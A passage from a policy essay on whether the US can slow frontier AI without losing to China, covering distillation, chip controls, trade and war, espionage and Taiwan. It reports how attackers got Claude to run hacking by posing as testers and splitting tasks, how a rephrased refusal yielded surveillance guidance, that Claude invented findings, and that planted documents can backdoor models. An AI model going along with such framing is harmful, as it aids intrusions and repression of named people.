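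|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halved | 8 times | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The last column is probably more accurate for large cuts, because a developer that has almost caught up has little left to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On these figures, halving compute would shorten the lead by about seven weeks to three months.

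If America halved its compute once, its lead over China would halve. If it instead capped its compute at today's level while China's doubled every year, the lead would halve every year and be gone after four. To keep its lead, America would therefore have to raise the cap as China's compute grew, or end it.

### Copying, and what happens when it stops

Distillation saves so much because a follower can skip much of the trial and error of training by using the solutions it produced. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries to reach a goal and learns from its successes and failures. In early 2024 the share was a twentieth. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model.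 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that American servers generate the data, and that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model.

The distillation campaigns have grown since Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February 2026. In September it said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. OpenAI and Google have also reported campaigns, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. These numbers show the scale of the campaigns, but how much the firms gained is harder to establish. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the firms in the February report had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed". Chinese academics object to the accusation itself because distillation is widely accepted in the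 industry, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They may be right to object to the word "theft", but that doesn't affect how much distillation shortens the US lead.

American developers have begun to defend their models against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses, so distillers pay even for failed attempts. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

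Those are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a developer can't hide everything, because the customer sees the code and the model's actions, and a rival can run the code to check whether it works. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February report and concentrated on software agents.

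Delaying a model's release keeps followers from copying it during the delay, without anyone having to detect the copying. In the earlier example, an American developer planned to release model M at the start of May. Suppose a Chinese developer could match M six months after its release by copying it, or the following June by its own efforts. With no delay, it would match M in November. A four-month delay would push that back to March, and a seven-month delay to June, when the Chinese developer would have matched M unaided. Any further delay would lose the American developer sales without slowing China further.

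ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models, and perhaps widen it, while limits on compute would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. A government could do both. But delaying a model's release would not reduce the risk of losing control of it inside the company that built it. And if the new defences against distillation work, Chinese developers will learn little from released models, so delaying releases would lose most of its effect on China.

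Stopping distillation would lengthen America's lead and let it slow for longer. Anthropic has claimed that doing this and tightening chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But stopping distillation could also push Chinese developers to become independent. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" American models. Hindustan Times reports that he accepted falling behind as a result of the ban. If other companies follow him, China will slow less when America does, which would be a bigger problem for an American slowdown than some copying.

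### Chip controls as a support for slowing

The 16-fold advantage depends partly on export controls. America and the Netherlands block sales to China of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and America also restricts sales of the best chips and the fast memory they need. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. China makes up some of the difference by buying the chips that America still allows, smuggling others, and renting chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, carrying training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

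By December 2026, the Commerce Department had made it much harder for China to rent compute remotely. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the new rules removed all the rented compute, IFP's ratio would rise from 16 to about 21. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about six weeks to the lead, before accounting for distillation. Anthropic postponed its next training run by about that long. Blocking smuggling would do less at first, because chips already in China would keep working.

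The evidence so far suggests that export controls are slowing Chinese developers. Tencent's president admitted that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later. Tom's Hardware reported delays at Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and a forecast that the gap could reach nine months. Smaller developers are worse off than Tencent or Alibaba because they have no other business to fund them through a year of delays. Individual models may still do well. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that export controls hold back a whole industry more easily than any one training run, so a single impressive Chinese model doesn't show that the controls have failed.

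US controls on chip exports to China will weaken with time. Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and brokers may find them computing power in countries such as Kazakhstan. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That wouldn't mean parity with the United States, because China may still be short of chips overall. Even so, a slowdown in the next two years would probably carry less risk of China catching up than a later one.

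### The case from America's total compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether the United States could slow down without endangering its national security. The slowdown he considers might cap the compute that developers use for research, while people continue to use AI as widely as before. He argues that national security allows this because the country's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

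Parrack puts the compute advantage at 9 to 1, well below IFP's 16 to 1, but he compares the two countries' totals, while IFP compares the leading developers. He also estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with IFP's calculation. At 3.25 months per doubling, 3.5 times as much compute gives a lead of about six months before distillation shortens it. That is already less than the lead Epoch observes, so there would be no gap for distillation to explain. If the lead depends on a single developer's compute, each doubling must add more than 3.25 months to it, and halving compute must shorten it by more too. At about seven months per doubling, the top of the Astral Codex Ten range, Parrack's 3.5 times would give the same 13-month lead that IFP's 16 gives at 3.25 months, but halving compute could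 eliminate the whole observed lead.

Parrack is less worried about research because America could run much more AI than China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine. If China spends half a unit on research and America matches it, America has 8.5 units left for other work and China has half a unit, so America can run 17 times as much AI. He also thinks pacing might not delay development much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays.

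He considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute when America can't.** Beijing could put its companies' chips into one project, while American rivals kept theirs apart. This would erode the advantage of any single American developer. Hindustan Times reports, however, that America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still found an American lead in compute when it assumed that China would pool almost everything by 2027, that America would pool hardly anything, and that America would go on enforcing its chip controls badly.
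- **Export controls might fail during a slowdown.** America would then be holding back while its main advantage shrank. Parrack suggests that America could set its research compute at, say, twice China's. A cap defined like that would rise as China's compute grew, which partly meets the objection. But officials would need to know how much compute China has, and the estimates of smuggling show how badly they could get it wrong.
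- **America might lose its lead by accident.** Parrack's figures offer two safeguards. America could put the compute it had held back into research again, and if the two countries' models were equally good, it could still field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This works less well if Chinese models are better. Nine copies of a weaker model may all miss a software flaw that one stronger model finds.

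Parrack's case is therefore strongest for a slowdown that leaves America level with China or slightly ahead. It also depends on America noticing a Chinese advance soon enough to respond, but China could keep its best model secret, as American companies do.

### Whether a small lead would grow

The lead has stayed roughly stable so far, but AI systems that do research could change that. Epoch expects developers with more compute to be able to run more of the best models as researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute ratio stays the same. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable. A Chinese developer would then need a year to do what its American rival did in just over six months, and without drafting, the lead would grow by more than five months a year.

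This supports slowing, since America could run at a little over half speed and still keep pace with China. But it also means that a long slowdown would lose more time than the table shows. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so halving compute would cut speed by about 30%. The loss would be 3.6 months over one year, close to the 3.25 months from IFP's figures, but 7.2 months over two years. IFP's method gives a one-off loss however long the cut lasts, but if AI does most of the research, the loss keeps growing.

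The greater danger is that China automates its research while America holds back. China would need seven months to close a seven-month lead if it advanced at the speed America did, but only three and a half at twice that speed. Chinese researchers quoted by Hindustan Times doubt that companies which rely on distillation will have the infrastructure for AI to build its own successors, and China's shortage of chips would also hold it back. But ChinaTalk's author believes that Chinese developers have copied the most, and come closest to America, in software agents, which automated research needs most. America's lead in the work that matters most for self-improvement could therefore be smaller than its overall lead.

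A delay of about six weeks is shorter than every estimate of the lead. Halving research compute for a few months would probably also set America back by less than its lead, even if IFP's estimate of the lost time is too low by half. A year's halt by America alone would exceed the current lead on most estimates, and it could be safe only if China made very little progress without new American models to copy. Between those extremes, the estimates are too uncertain to support a long slowdown with a fixed end date. They better support short slowdowns that America can reverse within weeks and renews only after rechecking China's compute and best models.

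## Whether states would rather sell AI than destroy with it

The case for racing assumes that a country with a lead in AI would use it to do grave harm to others. A common reply is that states mostly want to sell AI and gain influence with it, because they gain more from this than from ruining rivals, and others can punish them if they attack. On this view, only a few groups outside government want destruction, so an AI capability is a far smaller threat in a state's hands than in theirs.

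Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo made nearly all of this argument in "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race" (MIT Technology Review, January 2025). They compared AI with nuclear weapons and wrote that China would have to be careful about using AI against America, while extremist groups would abuse it with little hesitation.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports the claim about what China wants. It distinguishes four kinds of competition: a simple race to reach a benchmark first, an arms race built on secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that depends on whose systems the most people adopt. In its view, America is investing heavily in the first two, while China increasingly competes in the last two. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* adds that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. If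 so, China would have little to gain by pursuing it.

The comparison with terrorists is the least controversial part of the argument, but it is of limited use because states, unlike terrorists, have laboratories, armies and thousands of trained hackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 10% chance each year of using AI to kill 1,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. A state with a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war in which AI helps it kill 10 million people adds an average of 10,000. The state is the greater threat even though it is a hundred times less likely to attack. So the argument needs more than a difference in motive. It holds only if trade and the fear of punishment make an attack by a state unlikely enough to offset the greater damage a state could do.

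### Whether conquest pays

Angell made the classic case that modern conquest is unprofitable in *The Great Illusion*, written shortly before the First World War, when many people in Britain feared a German invasion. He argued that if a German army took London and emptied the Bank of England, the panic would spread to German banks and merchants, who relied on credit from London, and Germany would lose more than its army had seized. If the Germans instead left private property alone, its British owners would keep their wealth and no German would be richer. Angell thought this was what had happened when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871. He also noted that investors paid more for the bonds of small countries such as Belgium than for Germany's, so military power didn't seem to make a country safer for investors.

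Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied Germany's occupation of Belgium in the First World War and its conquests in the Second, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Industry gave an occupier more to take and more ways to coerce the people who ran it. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

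This is strong evidence against Angell's claim that modern wealth disappears when soldiers seize it. But a state can collect income from an occupied country without profiting from the war, and Germany lost both wars Liberman studied. Copeland (1996) argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that whether war is profitable depends on relative power. A large state that attacks a small one can win with few losses and absorb its economy. Germany did this to Czechoslovakia, and Iraq would have profited from Kuwait in 1990 if other countries had let it stay. A war between near equals causes far greater losses, and either side may be defeated.

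China and America are roughly equal in this sense, and both have nuclear weapons, so for now a war would almost certainly do either of them more harm than good. A decisive advantage in AI could change that. According to Transformer, American officials under President Biden came to believe that AI as capable as people was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate permanently. Someone who believes all three can still accept everything Angell wrote about the present. These officials feared a future state that trade and the threat of punishment would not restrain, because it could no longer lose.

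Conquest is also likely to be less profitable today because wealth depends more on knowledge. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, points out that employers can't force people to be creative, so they offer workers a share in the firm's success instead. An occupying army could force miners to dig coal, but it would have the same difficulty as employers in getting engineers to invent things.

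Advanced AI might weaken this protection. If AI systems did much of the inventing, an occupier would need the trained models and the chips to run them, but not the engineers' goodwill. AI would also make it easier to watch an occupied population, which would help with the repression Liberman describes. But the defenders could erase their models and wreck their chips before the troops arrived, and replacement chips would have to come from suppliers in several countries. Stealing a copy of a model is also much cheaper than invading for one, so AI probably gives states more reason to spy than to conquer.

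### How much trade restrains states

Even if war between great powers is unprofitable, states might fight for other reasons. The usual answer is that trade discourages war, because a country at war loses its customers. Most modern research has found that trade between two countries makes war between them somewhat less likely, according to *Desperate Measures* (2020). But scholars dispute even this effect, partly because countries at war often keep trading with each other.

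*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* helps to explain why states trade with their enemies during war. Every gain from trade can eventually pay for weapons, but some products take much longer than others to strengthen an army, so a government can keep trading in the slower ones during a short war. AI services would probably be among the first exports to stop, since a model that writes software for an enemy's banks can immediately do the same for its army. A country that earned a great deal from selling AI would therefore lose that income at once if it attacked its customers, which strengthens the argument that sellers have something to lose.

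The loss also has to be large enough to matter. Major wars cost so much that losing one trading partner may add little to the total. Gartzke estimates that since 1945 fewer than 4% of pairs of countries have traded enough for the loss to make a real difference. China and America could well be among them, because they trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. But AI is a small part of that trade, and America already restricts much of it.

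Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that if trade gives one country more to lose from fighting, its enemy may become more willing to escalate, so trade could raise or lower the overall chance of war. If China depended on selling AI abroad, it might be less likely to start a conflict, but an American president might be more willing to threaten it.

Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, puts less weight on the volume of trade. He argues that economic development, free markets and similar interests make military disputes less likely, and that these factors explain the peace between democracies that people usually credit to democracy itself. China has large markets but no competitive elections, so its place in the world economy is much more reassuring if markets keep the peace than if elections do.

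Democracy probably reduces conflict independently of economic factors. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tested whether Gartzke's economic variables were strongly enough related to both democracy and conflict to explain the link between them. Only financial openness in the 1980s was, and only with one measure of democracy. Data on financial openness were missing for the 1950s, and the trade variable couldn't be used for the 1960s because it didn't vary. China isn't a democracy, but development and trade could still make it less likely to fight.

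### Why trade failed in 1914

European countries traded more with one another in 1914 than they ever had and went to war anyway. Angell answered in a 1933 edition of his book that the war had confirmed how unprofitable war was. He had argued that war was futile and had never called it impossible. Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist who revived Angell's ideas in the 1980s, blamed leaders who expected a short war and did not understand how much damage it would do.

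This keeps the economic argument intact, but it offers little reassurance. If leaders could overlook losses as large as those of the First World War, trade protects people only when leaders can judge the cost of fighting. AI makes that cost harder to judge, because nobody has yet fought a war in which both sides had very advanced AI.

Copeland gives a different explanation, which is that leaders care less about the trade they have than about the trade they expect. He imagines a country that produces 100 units on its own and 110 when it trades freely with a partner. Trade leads it to specialise, so if the partner later cuts it off, its output falls to 85. It is then worse off than if it had never traded at all. Let p be the chance that trade stays open. Compared with never having traded, the country can expect

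10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15.

If p is 90%, trade is worth 7.5 units. At 60% it is worth nothing, and at 20% it is worth −10. If the country expects a war to leave it 5 units worse off, it does better to keep the peace when p is above 40% and to fight when p is below that, although it then loses either way. The formula doesn't include the present volume of trade, so a country trading more than ever can still have a reason to attack if it expects the trade to end.

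Copeland thinks this was Germany's position. Its leaders had good reason to believe that Britain would turn to imperial preference, a system of tariffs favouring its own empire, and that other powers would also restrict German trade. They fought to secure markets and raw materials for the long term. This explains the timing better than the level of trade does, since trade had been high for thirty years without a general war. Mulligan and Levy, in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, also find that economic ties helped keep the peace for much of the period but helped create the conditions that made a general war more likely after 1911. Governments used loans and trade deals, as well as armies, to get what they wanted from each other.

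The theory is hard to test because researchers can't ask dead leaders what they expected. Gartzke objects that it explains war by leaders' beliefs but explains too little about where those beliefs come from. Monteiro and Debs similarly argue that the theory is of limited use for prediction without a way to trace expectations to objective conditions.

Copeland later tested it in a book covering 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and claimed support in 86.7% of cases. In a 2016 review of the book, Benjamin Fordham pointed out that every case was a crisis, a war or the time leading up to one (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). That leaves out countries which had little conflict, such as Britain and America after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep that peace, Copeland's method would not count it, so the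 86.7% is weak evidence about how often trade prevents war. But if Copeland is right about Germany, that case alone shows that trade can be at a record high and still fail to restrain a great power.

Chip controls help America to slow down without losing its lead, but the theory implies that they also weaken China's stake in peace. Copeland traces the now-or-never pressure on Japan in 1941 to America cutting off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders tried three rounds of diplomacy and then went to war. China is in a milder version of the same position with advanced chips. Each new restriction gives its leaders more reason to expect further ones, which makes peaceful trade worth less to them.

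The chip controls on China are only loosely comparable to the oil embargo on Japan. Japan's navy could not sail without oil, whereas China can make inferior chips and is learning to make better ones. China also still sells America enormous quantities of other goods. The controls therefore probably raise the risk of war by much less than the embargo did. But a promise to relax them might not restore much confidence. In 1972 Soviet leaders believed that President Nixon could deliver more trade in return for better relations. By 1974, after Watergate, Congress had reasserted itself and they no longer believed this. Copeland thinks this did much to end the détente of the early 1970s. Chinese leaders would likewise have to wonder what a later Congress would do about chips.

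### What China's conduct shows

China's published plans for AI are mostly about industry. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy covered science, manufacturing, shopping, public services and government.

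These plans are good evidence that Chinese leaders want AI to make the country richer and expect its wide use to do so. They are weaker evidence of what China would do with a system far more powerful than any today, which they hardly discuss. Governments also write such documents partly for foreign readers. Wealth can pay for weapons, so a government that wanted to dominate its neighbours in twenty years might follow much the same industrial policy now.

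The release of open-weight models is stronger evidence of a government's priorities, because it is hard to reverse. A government that saw a model as a secret weapon would be unlikely to let a company give it to everyone, including the American army. Beijing has repeatedly let Alibaba and other companies release such models. Chinese officials therefore either don't think these models matter much for war or value the customers and influence they bring more than their military use.

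Open-weight releases also have a commercial explanation that has little to do with the state. Chinese developers are short of computing power and would struggle to serve hundreds of millions of foreign users themselves, but an open-weight model lets those users supply their own computing power. The companies can then earn money from cloud services and from businesses that want help. This fits the claim that Chinese companies want to sell AI, but companies make most decisions about releases, while the government would decide whether to attack. Beijing could also stop the releases once models became valuable enough to keep, which would tell foreigners more about its intentions than years of releases have.

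A state that only wants users has a reason to release open-weight models to as many people as possible, and some of those people may want to kill. China could therefore make terrorism easier by competing for customers, even if it intends no harm. China's interest in selling AI makes an attack by China look less likely, but that is no reason to expect it to keep dangerous capabilities from other people.

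Exports are also ambiguous because a foreign government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on Chinese systems may find it hard to defy China. The great powers used loans to gain similar leverage before 1914. Sales show that China values foreign customers, but not whether it values them for money or for leverage.

China is also building AI for its armed forces. The 2017 plan called for using AI in military command, war-gaming and equipment, and the 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta, for possible military use. China plainly expects to use AI in any war it has to fight, but that doesn't show that it means to start one. Armies prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and Hegseth has ordered AI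 into American military systems too.

A company's reasons for building a model can be a poor guide to how others will use it. For example, Meta released Llama to win over software developers, but Chinese military researchers used it too. Similarly, a model that Alibaba builds entirely for online shopping could be useful to the Chinese army.

Few people who fear China claim that it is developing AI mainly to destroy other countries, and none of this evidence suggests that it is. Amodei fears that China would dominate democracies, and a country can sell to people and dominate them at the same time. Britain did both in the nineteenth century. It was the world's leading trading nation when it fought China in the Opium War of 1839–42, largely to keep a market open. Fordham argues more generally that a valuable trading relationship can give a state a reason to intervene against anyone who threatens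 that relationship, including people inside the partner country. Selling and destroying are therefore not the only options, since a state can also use force to support its trade or coerce others without going to war.

### Hidden intentions

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the lack of any authority above states, would distrust all this evidence about motive. No government can be certain of another's intentions, and even an accurate reading may be out of date in ten years, when someone else is in charge. Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, whose views Copeland discusses, think insecurity pushes states to seek control over whatever they depend on. On this view, America should plan for what China could do with advanced AI.

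The objection is stronger for AI than for most technologies, because capability may change what a government wants. A state that would lose a war has good reason to trade, but if it becomes able to win with few losses, its leaders may come to prefer coercion. China has so far been behind in AI and unable to impose its will on America, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. America's promises to use a lead responsibly are just as untested.

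A state's ability to attack is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it will. The political scientist Alexander Wendt remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threatened America less than five North Korean ones. Britain could destroy most large American cities, but Americans don't worry that it will. If every capable state were a likely attacker, Americans should fear Britain and France more than almost any other country. Between 1945 and 1949, America was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although it had few bombs and could not have been sure of winning.

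Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. In the reply published by McAllister and colleagues in 2016, Copeland argued that Mearsheimer's theory overlooks the security dilemma. He thought states often see this danger and moderate their behaviour. He pointed to the growth of trade between America and China since 1985, which worst-case reasoning had trouble explaining. The tariffs and chip controls introduced since he wrote fit the realists' expectations better, but they also fit his, because he expected dependent states to worry about being cut off.

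Britain is reassuring because Americans know it well, as an old ally with a free press, an elected government and a long record. They know much less about what Chinese leaders would do with an overwhelming advantage, and what they do know is less comforting. So the British case is a reason to study intentions, but it doesn't show that China's are harmless. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* treats the same question as central. It suggests that whether AI development is a race depends on whether America and China are in an existential struggle, which can't be determined from download figures and export sales.

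### What follows for racing and for slowing

If states would rather sell AI than destroy with it, falling behind would threaten America's markets more than its survival. American companies would lose customers, the government would lose tax revenue, and more of the world would build on Chinese systems. Countries recover from such losses, and foreigners who got better or cheaper models would gain. This makes the case for racing much weaker, because almost any serious risk of catastrophe would outweigh a few years of lower sales.

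Lost sales could still become a security problem. Revenue pays for chips and research, so a country that sold more AI for a decade might end up with better weapons. Gartzke notes that if both sides can see that trade will strengthen one of them more, the other has a reason to dislike it. But such an advantage would take years to build, and America could respond in the meantime.

The argument also weakens one reason for slowing. Someone who fears China could favour a slower pace because it would leave Chinese developers less to copy. But if China would use the copies to make better office software, the copying would mainly harm the shareholders of American AI companies. A government might reasonably want to stop it, as it would any other infringement, but it wouldn't delay medical research to do so. Chip controls would also lose much of their justification.

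People sometimes apply the argument selectively, treating China as a harmless competitor when someone warns that a slowdown would let it take the lead, and as a menace when someone points out how much it learns from American models. Either view may be right, but no one can consistently hold both about the same capability.

Dropping the fear of China would still help those who want to slow down because of terrorism or loss of control, since they would keep their reasons and no longer face the main objection to acting on them. It would leave no reason to slow down for those whose only aim was to keep AI from China. Loss of control would remain a danger because a company rushing to sell its product can be as careless as one rushing to win a war.

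How much weight policy should give the argument depends on how sure anyone can be of it. In the earlier example, if China would use a lead only to sell software, America should slow only if the chance that China does the same is above one third. If China would use a lead for attack or subjugation, that threshold rises to 92%. Suppose America is 90% sure that China only wants to sell. Averaging the two outcomes puts the threshold at about 62%, slightly higher than the 60% in the original table. If America is 99% sure, the threshold falls to 38%. With these numbers, the evidence that China wants customers would have to be close to conclusive before it made much difference to whether America should race.

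## Coercion, espionage and pre-emptive attack between rival states

A state that doesn't want to destroy its rivals can still cut off their supplies, steal their secrets, help other governments watch dissidents, or win a limited war. It can also frighten a rival into attacking first. Slowing frontier AI development would reduce some of these harms much more than others.

### Power over customers

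The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term **weaponized interdependence** for states' use of economic networks as weapons. Many networks run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment messages. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

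In AI, America has used this power most openly, through its chip controls, and China seems to fear that it will do so again. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Beijing blocks American AI services and had bought none of the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. He thinks the Chinese government may worry that a supplier could cut it off in a crisis, or that models could contain hidden instructions. American research suggests that 250 planted documents are enough to give a model a secret trigger. Foreign users of Chinese models have similar worries. The security firm CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

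A supplier's leverage depends on what it sells. It can switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that a hospital has downloaded. The hospital may still need the supplier's chips and updates, though. China and the United States would both like to be the supplier that other countries can't easily leave. In one scenario in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. Anthropic wants Washington to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese companies can't gain those footholds.

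Slowing frontier development would do little about this. Lohn and Asia Society both see China as competing for wide adoption, with free models that are good enough for many uses. A tax office that wants a cheap model to sort its letters doesn't need the best one. An American slowdown might even help Chinese sellers slightly by narrowing the gap in quality. Customers can protect themselves better by making sure they can change suppliers quickly. A government that could switch in a month has much less to fear from either country than one that would need three years.

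### Spying and hidden access

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. The company named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

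A person chose each target and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences. The group's software then divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. After a person approved the break-in, Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by its value to spies. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results.

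This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not explain how the company traced the group to the Chinese state. Lohn accepted the attribution but was unimpressed by the methods, which were the usual hacking techniques tried many more times. In April 2026 he judged that AI could greatly increase China's ability to break into computers, but that the danger was still "more hypothetical than realized".

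In February 2024, American and allied security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had hidden in the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases for at least five years. The targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a war or crisis. China denied involvement. Such access can be coercive even if it is never used, because an American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider the risk of blackouts at home.

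Slowing frontier AI development would not have prevented the Volt Typhoon or GTG-1002 campaigns. Volt Typhoon relied largely on tools already built into its victims' systems. GTG-1002 used an Anthropic model that was already on sale, along with freely available hacking software, so stricter checks on Anthropic's customers would have been more useful. Slowing development would delay better tools for both attackers and defenders.

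Lohn points out that defensive work can also help attackers. When a company publishes a patch, hackers can use it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. AI makes this faster, while some systems still can't easily be shut down for an update. If America finds and patches flaws faster than its own companies can install the patches, it could give Chinese hackers new ways to attack them. Delaying those disclosures by a few weeks might help more than delaying the next model's training by a few weeks.

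### Stealing the models themselves

A state can also steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The state then has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can run it without the developer's monitoring.

Lohn says that China had limited reasons to steal AI models until recently. The best models now offer an advantage in hacking, and their developers hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. Anthropic also kept its Mythos model from general release, so Lohn thinks China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Delaying a model's release therefore makes it harder to distill but gives rivals more reason to steal it.

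Theft of a frontier model could shrink America's lead more than a modest slowdown would. Suppose American companies lead by eight months and there is a 25% chance that China will steal their best model this year and eliminate the lead. The expected lead is then six months. If better security cut the risk to 5%, the expected lead would rise to 7.6 months. That gain of about seven weeks would more than offset Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation overstates the damage because China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

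Slowing AI development helps only if companies use the time to improve security. If America pauses without improving security, thieves have longer to steal the best model and build on it. Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. The laws in California and New York require incident reports but are vague about defences. He suggests binding federal rules like those for pipelines and railways.

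### Surveillance for other governments

Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper that powerful AI could remove that need, and says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent.

American models can be used for the same work, even when their developer forbids it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three mobile networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It can identify people by their voices and write a dossier on any phone number, and the customer had Claude remove the warrant requirement for these dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban presumably did not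 shut down the platform, which runs on locally installed models.

Chinese security officials also used Claude. In one case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

None of these cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so slowing frontier development would not have stopped them. Better checks on customers and more reliable refusals would have helped more. Slowing could postpone a system able to replace much of a secret police force, but it would not delay China's use of one for long unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

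### A war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing enemy air defences. The software ranked radars and missile sites by value and vulnerability, then worked out which to jam first and how to assign aircraft over several days. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic found links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

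The software shows that a commercial lead is not automatically a military one, since a rival's researchers can use the leader's product. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network, so losing access to Claude might not have ended the project. The software provides little evidence about whether China will attack.

Falling behind in AI would matter more in a war over Taiwan than in the market for commercial software. China could be tempted to attack even without global dominance if it expected to win around Taiwan before America could intervene. If both countries slowed equally, the outcome would still depend mostly on ships, missiles and drones. But if America alone slowed, and for longer than its lead, China might gain an advantage it could use in such a war. This is the most concrete military reason for America to stay level or slightly ahead.

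### How a lead might become domination

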